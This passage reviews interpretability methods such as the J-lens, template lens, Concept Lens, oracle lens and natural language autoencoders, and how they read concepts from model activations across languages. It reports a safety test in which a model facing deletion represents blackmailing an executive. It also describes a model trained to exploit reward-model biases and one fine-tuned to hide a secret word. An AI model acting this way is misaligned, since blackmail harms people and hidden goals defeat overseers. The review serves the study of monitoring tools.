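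| *star* | (2, 2) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| *hole* | (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| *coffee* | (−1, 4) | −1 + 8 = 7 | −2 + 4 = 2 |

The logit lens ranks *coffee* first and the J-lens ranks *black* first. The J-lens score can also be written with $J$ applied to the row instead of the vector:

$$u_w \cdot (J h) = (J^\top u_w)\cdot h$$

For *black*, $J^\top u_w$ is (1, 3), and (1, 3) · (1, 2) is again 7. So (1, 3) is the direction of *black* in this middle layer.

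Suppose (1, 2) is exactly the vector this model uses for *black hole*. The J-lens still returns *black*, *star*, *hole*, *coffee*. *Black hole* can't come first because it isn't one of the four tokens being ranked. Using a better $J$ or the tuned lens would change the tokens' scores but wouldn't add a fifth token.

Gurnee and colleagues write that the concepts the J-lens can name are "exactly the set of concepts that have a single-token name". It's worth checking both whether every concept the J-lens can name has a single-token name and whether the J-lens can name every concept that has one.

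By construction, a single entry can't name anything outside the vocabulary, but a vocabulary can include whole phrases. Qwen's has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Nanda's group noticed these tokens in J-lens readouts of ambiguous English text, including lines of poetry and crossword clues, and has preliminary evidence that they help the model identify the kind of text it is processing. Nanda suspects that models built mainly for English do something similar but have no token that would reveal it. The J-lens may therefore name a concept in one model and miss it in another only because their vocabularies differ.

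A concept with a single-token name may still not appear in the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number tokens appeared at twenty positions. Similarly, the model continued a story correctly in the past tense, but *past* appeared only when the question was about tense. The J-lens can name a concept with a single-token name only if the model also holds the concept in a form it is ready to put into words.

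Most of what a vector contains is not captured by a short list of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues approximated vectors as sums of a few token directions, usually no more than 25, and these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Some of the rest is routine information that nobody would need to name, such as whether the current token is the first digit of a page range.

### What happens as names get longer

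Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of name length with 126 multi-hop prompts, which require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the concept *spider*. They chose prompts whose unstated concepts had names of one to four tokens, and counted how often each lens ranked the concept in its top ten.

The J-lens did well on concepts with one-token names and got sharply worse as the names got longer. When the hidden concept in a prompt was photosynthesis, its closest result was *phot*.

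Longer names tend to be rarer, but a comparison on the same prompts makes it unlikely that the model was simply worse at representing those concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each whole word from passages that lead up to it, and readouts with those directions were about equally good at every length. The information was in the model, but the J-lens had no row for it. With 126 prompts spread over four lengths, each group is small, so the trend is more reliable than the size of the drop at any one length.

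Averaging the J-lens scores of a word's pieces, which is the obvious repair, didn't help. One difficulty is that a model produces the pieces in sequence:

$$P(\textit{photosynthesis}) = P(\textit{phot}) \times P(\text{the rest} \mid \textit{phot})$$

The second factor applies only after the model has written *phot*. A derivative for the whole word would therefore require generating its first pieces, which the J-lens does not do. An average also ignores order, so it gives *black hole* and *hole black* the same vector, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out.

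The same paper runs a controlled test of how much a word's pieces reveal about the word. It takes 500 words that are single tokens in all five of its models and splits each in two, as in *air* + *port*. It then checks whether the J-lens directions of the pieces are closer to the original word's direction than to those of the other 499 words.

| Model | First piece only | Average of both pieces |
|---|---|---|
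| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.2% | 52.4% |

Averaging helped a little in four models and hurt in the fifth. Choosing among 500 words is also much easier than choosing among every word and phrase a model might represent.

### What the list leaves open

The best-known example of a fragment in a safety setting comes from a test in which the model works as an email assistant. It learns from the company's mail that it is about to be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens as the model processed this information, and at one point the top entries were *black*, the start of *blackmail*, and *ext*, presumably the start of *extortion*.

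A fragment like *black* is ambiguous because many names share it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the J-lens ranked *black* eighth when Llama-3.1-8B had to use the concept of a black hole to reach the answer *event horizon*. The same entry could have come from *black coffee* or *blackmail*.

Whole words can be ambiguous too. *Bug* has a single row for both insects and software faults, so a high score for *bug* shows that the vector lines up with that row, but not which meaning was responsible.

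The opposite problem is one concept spread over several rows. *Big* and *large* have separate rows, as do *limit* and *Limit*, and so do translations of the same word. These near-duplicates can fill the top of a list and push out other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that up to about 25 token directions were active at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, with colleagues (2026), suspected that many of these were facets of a single idea. Gurnee and colleagues later found support for this in further analyses, which put the number of separate ideas at around six, with only one or two in any given layer.

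A list also has no grammar. Gurnee and colleagues note that *spider*, *legs* and *eight* could all appear without any sign of how they are connected. This could matter a great deal in a safety setting, because a list with *user*, *manager* and *lie* would look the same whether the user lied to the manager or the manager lied to the user.

A ranked list also does not show what the model is doing with a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a concept, the concept's name appeared in the readouts about as often as when they only mentioned it. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant lowered the rate, but not to zero. If *manipulation* appears in a readout, the model may be planning it, noticing it in someone else, or trying to avoid it.

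Only some of these problems come from tokenization. A bigger vocabulary, with separate rows for *blackmail* and *black hole*, would reduce the problem of fragments. It would not help with word senses or grammar, and it would probably scatter each concept over even more rows.

### Splitting scores into shared features

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, tackle word senses and scattered synonyms by breaking the rows themselves into parts. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, where most researchers train one on the model's internal vectors. It rewrites each row as the average row $\mu$, plus a few features $d_i$ with weights $z_{w,i}$, plus a remainder $r_w$:

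$$u_w = \mu + \sum_i z_{w,i}\,d_i + r_w$$

In their main experiments each row uses at most 256 features out of tens of thousands. If $\tilde h$ is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the token's score splits up in the same way:

$$u_w\cdot\tilde h = \mu\cdot\tilde h + \sum_i z_{w,i}\,(d_i\cdot\tilde h) + r_w\cdot\tilde h$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one feature. In one example, Qwen3.5-2B processed "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", and the logit lens scored *bug* above *insect* by 20.37. The features contributed 20.43 and the remainder −0.06. The features with the largest contributions related to software defects, so the decomposition shows which meaning of *bug* was responsible.

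To test this more widely, He and colleagues used sentences in which people had labeled the meaning of an ambiguous word. They picked eight features for each meaning from training sentences, then used those features to classify the word's meaning in new sentences. Accuracy was 89.9% on Qwen3.5-2B, 92.3% on Qwen3.5-9B and 79.8% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 41–42% when they shuffled the training labels. The vector contains information about the meaning of *bug* that a single score for the word leaves out.

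The same internal vector can also yield a word or its translation, depending on the language of the text used to fit the lens. He et al. fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same vectors. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens ranked *London* first and the Chinese-fitted lens ranked 伦敦, the Chinese for London, first. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses had different top tokens for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. For two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language, the figure was only 1–10%.

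When the top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both in 60–61% of cases on Ministral and 44% on Qwen3.5-9B. So the two lenses often detected something in common but produced different words for it. In the other cases, the choice of text used to fit the lenses may have changed more than the wording.

The decomposition is only approximate. He and colleagues counted a reconstructed score difference as adequate if it favoured the correct token and was off by less than half. Between 72% and 81% of differences met this fairly loose standard, depending on the model, which was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method. When they rebuilt the whole unembedding matrix of Gemma-4-E2B from its features, the model's top token stayed the same only 33% of the time.

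The features also depend partly on the training run. On Qwen3.5-2B, when two runs agreed on a group of related tokens, a third run recovered 72–75% of that group.

Sparse Readout Prism doesn't remove the single-token limit, because it only explains the scores of existing tokens, and *black hole* has no score. It could help indirectly if *black* in an astronomy prompt drew on different features from *black* in a prompt about coffee. The tests by He and colleagues covered meanings of whole words, so whether this works for fragments is an open question.

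### When fragments are enough

A person who reads *black* and *ext* alongside the emails would probably guess what they mean, because each fragment narrows the possible meanings of the other and the affair provides most of the remaining context. The J-lens also returns whole words related to the same situation. In their safety evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues found *leverage*, *panic* and *manipulation*, none of which requires the vocabulary to have an entry for *blackmail*.

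*Prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions for a model in the text it reads, is an even easier case. Both words are tokens, and they appeared as separate entries when a model read suspicious search results. Neither entry names the attack by itself, but together they gave an expert a new hypothesis. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of prompt injection on first reading the example himself.

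*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gave models the original prompt and the correct first token of a hidden concept, and they completed the full name in 89.9% of cases. The success rate would probably be lower in monitoring. The prompts were written to point to one concept, so some of the success must come from the prompt. The models also received the correct first token, whereas someone reading a real list has to pick it out from among the wrong ones.

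How much the missing rows matter therefore depends on who or what reads the list. Nanda suggests giving the top ten tokens at every position to another language model, which could combine *prompt* and *injection* as a person would. A simple alarm triggered by chosen words can't combine tokens. It can't be set for *blackmail*, which has no row, and if it were set for *black*, it would also go off for unrelated uses such as black coffee.

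## Reading whole words and phrases from internal vectors

The simplest way to let a readout return *blackmail* is to add whole words to the list it ranks, each with its own direction. More elaborate methods generate new candidates for each vector, or drop the list and have a language model describe the vector in sentences. Each step lets a tool express more but makes its output harder to check.

### The template lens

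Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens as an extension of the J-lens. It ranks about 12,700 common words, however many tokens each one takes. For each word, Anthropic's model Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The passages cover varied topics and never use the word. The researchers run the model they are studying on these passages and record the vector at the last position. The model is then about to output the word but hasn't produced any of its tokens, so it doesn't matter how the tokenizer would split it.

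If $\mu_w$ is the average of these vectors for the word $w$ at one layer, and $\mu$ is the average over all the words, the word's template is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the vectors vary in each direction, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. Multiplying by the inverse, a step called whitening, gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the passages leading up to *blackmail* shift the average by (2, 1). Ignoring $\lambda$, the template is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The first number shifted further, but the template gives much more weight to the second because the first varies so much across all passages.

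Templates are the whole-word directions that did about equally well at every name length in the multi-hop test, and about as well as the J-lens on one-token names. To read a vector, the researchers take its inner product with every template and rank the words by the results. On the blackmail emails, this template lens returned *blackmail*, while the J-lens returned *black* and *ext*.

Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to expect the two lenses to agree. According to a result called Stein's lemma, if vectors $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution, then for any smooth function $g$

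$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

Let $g$ be the probability that the next word is $w$. The left side is then close to what the J-lens computes for a one-token word, and the right side is the template, up to scale. But real vectors aren't Gaussian, and the two lenses give different results. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes returns the final answer in early layers, where it should return the intermediate step. It is also unreliable in the last layer, where it ranked the model's next word in the top ten only 67% of the time when that word was on the list. A few words ranked near the top in many transcripts where they made no sense, and the researchers removed them from the list.

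The list is the bigger limitation, because someone has to choose it in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, by Gong, Huang and Wang, measured how much such a list leaves out, using 2,400 prompts with hidden concepts of two to four tokens. A list of 12,800 entries contained only 10.8% of the concepts, and tripling it to 38,400 raised this to 25.7%. When a concept was on the longer list, the template lens ranked it in the top ten for 77–91% of prompts, depending on the model, so most of the lens's failures came from missing entries.

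The template lens can name words and phrases that span several tokens, but only if they are on its word list. This helps safety teams, which can add *blackmail* without retraining the model or its tokenizer. The public version for Qwen3.6-27B, in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, has 13,174 entries, including *ice cream* and *New Zealand*, and a larger edition adds 557 phrases. But somebody has to think of each new concept, and adding it takes a few hundred runs of the model. The list would be harder to write for languages with many word endings, since each form of a word would need its own template unless the researchers decided which forms to pool.

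### Concept Lens

Gong, Huang and Wang propose Concept Lens, a method that builds a new list of candidate names for each prompt. Its PROPOSE stage generates the names, and its SCORE stage compares them with the vector. In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to use the concept of a *black hole* to reach the answer *event horizon*.

1. PROPOSE picks tokens from the top 100 of the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens of a concept. *Black* is one of them.
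2. It shows the model the original prompt, adds that a model reading it will think of a concept, and supplies *black* as the concept's first token. The model completes the name in several likely ways, using at most four tokens in all. One completion is *black hole*. Up to 25 candidates go forward at each layer.
3. SCORE puts each candidate into a fixed text, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris.
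4. It collects the model's vectors from the sentence about Paris and subtracts the usual vector at each position. The candidate is the only part of the text that changes, so whatever remains should come from the candidate.
5. It compares the result with the original vector and ranks the candidates together with the ordinary tokens. *Black hole* comes first.

In symbols, step 4 gives the candidate $C$ a vector

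$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl(h_t(C) - \mu_t\bigr)$$

where $h_t(C)$ is the model's vector at position $t$ of the Paris sentence, $\mu_t$ is the average there over a set of calibration words, and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to one. The weights favour positions where the vectors of one-token words agree best with their J-lens directions. If the Paris sentence and the original prompt use the same layer, the score in step 5 is

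$$\text{score}_C = m\;\mathrm{unit}\bigl(\mathrm{norm}(J v_C)\bigr)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(J h)$$

The function unit scales a vector to length one, and $m$ is the typical length of an unembedding row, so candidates and tokens are on the same scale. When the layers differ, an extra step first converts $v_C$ from one layer to the other.

The vectors from step 4 preserve a word's identity. In the test with 500 split words, Concept Lens found the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% for averaging the J-lens directions of the pieces. It did less well on pairs of concepts that share a first token, such as *black hole* and *black coffee*, telling the two apart in 19 to 26 of 37 pairs, depending on the model.

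The full method ranked the hidden concept in the top ten for an average of 36.6% of the 2,400 prompts across five models. With the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that changes how derivatives pass through parts of the model and gives clearer readouts in early layers, the average rose to 54.5%. The template lens reached 21.7% with its list of 38,400. The table breaks down the R-lens results:

| Model | PROPOSE found the concept | Top ten, full method | Top ten, no lens clue in PROPOSE | Top ten, concept supplied |
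|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6% | 61.9% | 41.3% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 52.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6% | 55.7% | 46.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0% | 40.3% | 52.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 61.8% | 55.3% | 81.8% |

The bottleneck is proposing the right name. When the researchers added the correct concept to the candidates by hand, SCORE ranked it in the top ten for 82–96% of prompts. The J-lens version shows the same gap, succeeding on 23–47% of prompts with the full method and 80–99% with the concept supplied.

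For all these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the concept reaches the top ten in any layer of a wide band (52 layers in Qwen3.6-27B), which is a lenient criterion.

PROPOSE also reads the prompt, so it can guess *black hole* from a description of one without information from the model's internal vectors. The column without a lens clue measures how often such guesses succeed. Guessing accounts for most of the successes in all five models, and in Qwen3.6-27B the method worked better without the clue.

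SCORE, at least, depends on the vector. The researchers tested this with pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts, keeping only pairs where PROPOSE had found both concepts. With the prompt's own vector, the concept reached the top ten in 61–87% of cases. When they swapped in the partner prompt's vector and kept the same candidates, the rate fell to 1–10%.

Concept Lens is good at confirming which of several suggested concepts a vector contains. It is less clear whether it could find a concept that the text doesn't suggest, such as a plan the model has formed. In one example, the model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, and *contradiction between the statements* ranked high only for the version that contradicted itself. The model's answer didn't reveal the contradiction, but a careful reader could have found it in the puzzle. For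 a concept with no trace in the text, PROPOSE would depend on the first-token clue, so the single-token limit would still partly apply.

### The oracle lens

The oracle lens needs neither a word list nor a first token. Gurnee and colleagues start by training a model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template-like vector. They use it to build a dictionary of phrase vectors, and approximate many of the studied model's vectors as sums of dictionary entries. These sums serve as training examples for a second model, the oracle, which takes a vector and proposes phrases. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the oracle for phrases that account for more of the vector:

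$$h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k\, r(p_k), \qquad c_k \ge 0$$

Here $p_k$ is a phrase, $r(p_k)$ is its vector from the reconstructor, and $c_k$ is its weight. The reconstructor stays frozen during this last stage, which prevents the two models from being trained together to use phrases in ways that don't match their apparent meanings.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance in the assistant's turns. That figure isn't comparable with the 10% ceiling for sums of token directions, because whitening changes how much each direction contributes to the variance.

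On the blackmail emails, the oracle produced ten phrases of four tokens each at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off, including *blackmail him by revealing* and *personal leverage over him*. Phrases like these have some of the grammar that a list of tokens lacks, so a reader can tell that the plan is to blackmail a man by revealing something. On a piece of faulty code, the oracle produced *delete keys while iterating*, which describes the bug.

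At most positions, though, the phrases only predict the upcoming text. They read as comments on the situation mainly at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries. At the timestamp of the email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model continued the text from the same point, it wrote only "2 hours ago". Nothing in the oracle's output marks whether a phrase is a comment or a prediction, so the reader has to work it out.

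Gurnee and colleagues present the oracle lens through examples, and two of the nine they show are the best of five attempts. Gong, Huang and Wang compared a public oracle lens with Concept Lens on the 2,400 prompts, using a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B. They found the hidden concept in the oracle lens's output for 2.2% of prompts, while Concept Lens scored 1.1% with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. All three scores were probably low because the comparison used layer 44, the layer the public oracle reads, and first tokens become readable mainly around layers 50 to 60. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, but it does show that the results depend heavily on which layer is read.

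The same researchers compared costs on that model, leaving out the cost of fitting the J-lens:

| Method | Layers covered | Preparation (hours on one A100 GPU) | Storage | Typical time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens (38,400 entries) | 52 | 20–30, plus 1,500–2,000 US dollars for writing passages | 43 GiB | 0.6 seconds |
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | 5 GiB | 4.4 seconds |
| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) | 169 GiB | 5.1 seconds |

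### Asking a model what a vector means

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, insert an internal vector into a model and have the model describe it in free text. Both need little preparation. Neither restricts the answer to a fixed list, so the output isn't limited to single tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes to recover words that had been split into several tokens.

A language model will write something plausible whatever vector it receives. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites a 2026 study, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, which found that familiar word associations can override what the vector contains. For instance, given a vector from a text about a purple banana, the model might write *yellow*.

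In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer open-ended questions about vectors, to overcome the limits of probes that can return only a number or a single token. Later researchers called such models activation oracles, which are separate from the oracle lens. The training data comes from conversations where an instruction in the prompt sets some property in advance, so the researchers know the right answers to questions about it.

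An activation oracle can name a concept in response to an open question. If a researcher instead asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, the question already supplies the concept, and the oracle can only detect it. The oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several activation oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted the oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

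### Natural language autoencoders

The main subject of that paper, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does without questions. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of a token's usual starting vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimizes the average squared error,

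$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description of the vector $h$, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the error directly, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a small error as its reward.

The verbalizer wrote nonsense without initial training, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each vector. By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an NLA uses ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

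English descriptions can express concepts that no single token can. In one test from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. SAE features picked up individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the NLA's descriptions named the underlying idea of known reward-model biases. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. Descriptions from NLAs trained deeper in the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

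Researchers can test whether a verbalizer does more than rewrite the text around a vector by using *Taboo* models, which are fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve such models, and the descriptions stated the secret word at 14–27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbalizer describe the difference between a Taboo model's vector and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

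So the verbalizer can report things that the text doesn't state. But the secret words in the twelve-model test were *moon*, *ship* and *snow*, which are common enough to have their own tokens in most English-heavy vocabularies. The test is good evidence that NLAs read vectors, but it provides little evidence about how they handle rare or multi-token names.

### How often free-text readouts make things up

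NLAs get many details wrong. In one case, the source text gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, but the description gave several other names that contradicted one another. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and had another model check each one against the source text. They found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims.

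That range probably overstates how many claims are false. The checker was given only the text before the vector, so a correct guess about what comes next or a correct statement about the model's reasoning could count as unsupported.

The descriptions were still useful. A second model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. A description with every name wrong can still convey enough about the topic, style and last few words to identify the text.

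Studies disagree about how more training affects the reliability of the claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training on Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a steeper decline on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. The studies used different models and judged claims differently, so their results may not conflict. None found that better reconstruction makes the claims more reliable.

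An experiment in the same study helps explain why. The researchers asked Claude to write false summaries for the preparatory stage and trained an NLA from them. This NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained from honest summaries, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The researchers suggest that a few true details may be enough for the reconstructor. Claude's false summaries still almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still explained 67% of the variance. The researchers tested only one small model and used less data than Anthropic did.

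Lek and colleagues identify another problem with the reward. For vectors of length one, the smallest expected error after a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all vectors that fit the description. Suppose a vector points left, right, up or down with equal probability. A description that correctly says "horizontal" leaves left and right, whose average is zero, so it earns no more than saying nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector to clean up, and then "horizontal" does help. In their tests on three models, confabulation grew less than with the standard reward and most of the gain in usefulness remained. The new reward still doesn't require claims to be true.

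The errors matter most for names. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of an NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Many of the concepts that token lists miss are similarly specific, such as people, places and technical terms. Although an NLA can write these names, readers have little reason to believe they are correct.

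Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Anthropic advises users to read the descriptions for themes and to confirm findings by other methods.

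Checking against the source text can confirm only claims about the text, not claims about what the model is planning, which a safety monitor would be looking for. Running an NLA on everything is also impractical because it generates hundreds of tokens for each vector. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less because its reconstructor is frozen, but they didn't measure this.

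### Tests outside English

Mehta and colleagues ran the broadest test outside English, using Patchscopes on 14 languages. They tested only whether the model could repeat a word from its vector, not whether it could name an unstated concept, which is harder.

There is little evidence on how well NLAs work across languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five conversations in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers also translated NLA descriptions into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the reconstructor depends little on English wording. Lek and colleagues include the language of a text among the properties that a reader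 has to identify from its description. But recognizing that a text is in Hindi is much easier than naming the concepts in it. None of these tests measures how accurate the descriptions are in each language.

Gurnee and colleagues report no tests of the template lens or the oracle lens outside English, and the 2,400 prompts for Concept Lens are all about English concepts. The recipe for templates does not require English, as long as someone can write good passages leading up to each word.

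Concept Lens would be harder to transfer. In a script that the tokenizer splits into bytes, the first-token clue could be a pair of bytes such as E0 A4, which narrows the search very little. Length limits would also be an obstacle because they are measured in tokens. Concept Lens allows four per concept, and the longest oracle-lens phrases that Gurnee and colleagues describe have sixteen. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the Concept Lens tests, the average Odia word has more than sixteen tokens. Researchers could raise the Concept Lens limit, but the search would take longer. At the current limit, the method couldn't propose most Odia words.

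## Token readouts in other languages and scripts

When a model works in a language other than English, a token readout of its middle layers often returns English words. A readout can return English because of what the vocabulary contains, whatever language the model is using, so these words do not by themselves show that the model is processing the text in English. If models do process every language in English, a monitor that looks for English words would work in all of them.

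### English words in the middle of Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave *fleur* ("flower") and left the translation blank. The model correctly continued with 花, but the logit lens ranked *flower* first in the middle layers and 花 first only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readouts for translations into Chinese were close to random before layer 41, and English led from there to layer 70.

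The researchers also had the models fill in a missing word in a sentence and, in a separate task, repeat a word. English rose first in almost every combination of task, language and model size. The exception was repeating Chinese words, where Chinese rose alongside English or before it.

To choose test words, they searched Llama 2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and whose English translations are single tokens too. They translated these words into German, French and Russian, and dropped any that began with the same token as the English word, such as *photographier*. Many of the translations took several tokens:

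| Language | Test words | Single-token words |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian (7B model only) | 99 | 1 |

They scored each language by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right word $w_\ell$ in that language:

$$P(\text{language } \ell) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t \mid h)$$

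Eight tokens match the start of *flower*, including *f*, *fl* and *flow*. The two that match the start of 花 are the character's own token and the byte E8, the first of its three bytes. The score can detect the right word, but E8 is also the first byte of 4,095 other code points, so seeing it at the top of a list would not identify 花.

The choice of words also favored English, since every concept in the test had a one-token English name. The results don't show what the logit lens would return for a concept whose English name takes several tokens.

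Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when the vocabulary has tokens for the other language, which would explain the Chinese exception. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation. Only one Estonian word had its own token, yet when the model repeated Estonian words, Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, much as Chinese did. Short fragments may have inflated the Estonian score, because a fragment that begins the right word can also begin many others.

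### Longer text and more languages

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write open-ended sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used GPT-4o to check whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared in the logit-lens readouts. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in two of the models they mostly did not appear for words such as *du* and *le*. In one Dutch example, *growing* appeared several tokens before Llama-3.1-70B wrote *kweken* ("grow").

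The check favored English because GPT-4o could give full marks for part of a phrase, such as *turned* for a Dutch verb meaning "turned out". The check also looked only for English equivalents, so the results don't show how often the readouts also contained the Dutch or Mandarin word. Words spelled the same in Dutch and English, such as *water*, can't count as evidence either way.

The study also reports how each model tokenizes its test words, so it is possible to check whether heavier splitting goes with more English:

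| Model | Mandarin words that went through English | Tokens per Mandarin test word | Single-token test words (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% | 1.41 | 50 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 3.52 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55% | 1.80 | 35 |
| Aya-23-35B | 41% | 1.47 | 47 |

How much a tokenizer splits a language doesn't explain how English a model's readouts are, at least across the four models Schut and colleagues studied. Gemma and Aya split Mandarin about equally little, but Gemma's readouts were far more English. Schut and colleagues suggest that training data may be a reason, since Aya's covered 23 languages and Gemma's was mainly English. They also suggest that smaller models may rely more on English.

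Llama's readouts for harmless Dutch sentences, such as one about shopping with friends, included sexually explicit words. Explicit words appeared at a rate of 18.35% in Dutch and 6.25% in English. Meta had safety-tuned this model in eight languages, not including Dutch. A simple monitor that flags keywords in these readouts would probably raise more false alarms in Dutch than in English.

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tested an Aya model with 8 billion parameters. For each of 13 languages, they added up the probabilities of synonyms so that any reasonable word counted. When the model translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in its later-middle layers, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, but English still scored highest.

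The paper attributes the Japanese readouts to similarities between the languages. Shared characters could also explain them, because Japanese and Chinese writing have many characters in common. The test set minimizes shared tokens, which makes this explanation less likely, but related characters could still have similar rows. The source language in this example was English, so English words in the readouts could come from the prompt.

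A version of Llama 2 adapted for Chinese gave mostly Chinese readouts on the same task. Its developers had trained it on a large amount of Chinese text and added 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary. Either change could have made the readouts more Chinese, so this comparison can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of training data.

### Why a readout might be in English

Researchers disagree about what these results show the middle layers are doing. Schut and colleagues argue that models choose content words in a space centred on English. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. A third possibility is that the model works in the language of the text, as Schut and colleagues believe it does for grammatical words.

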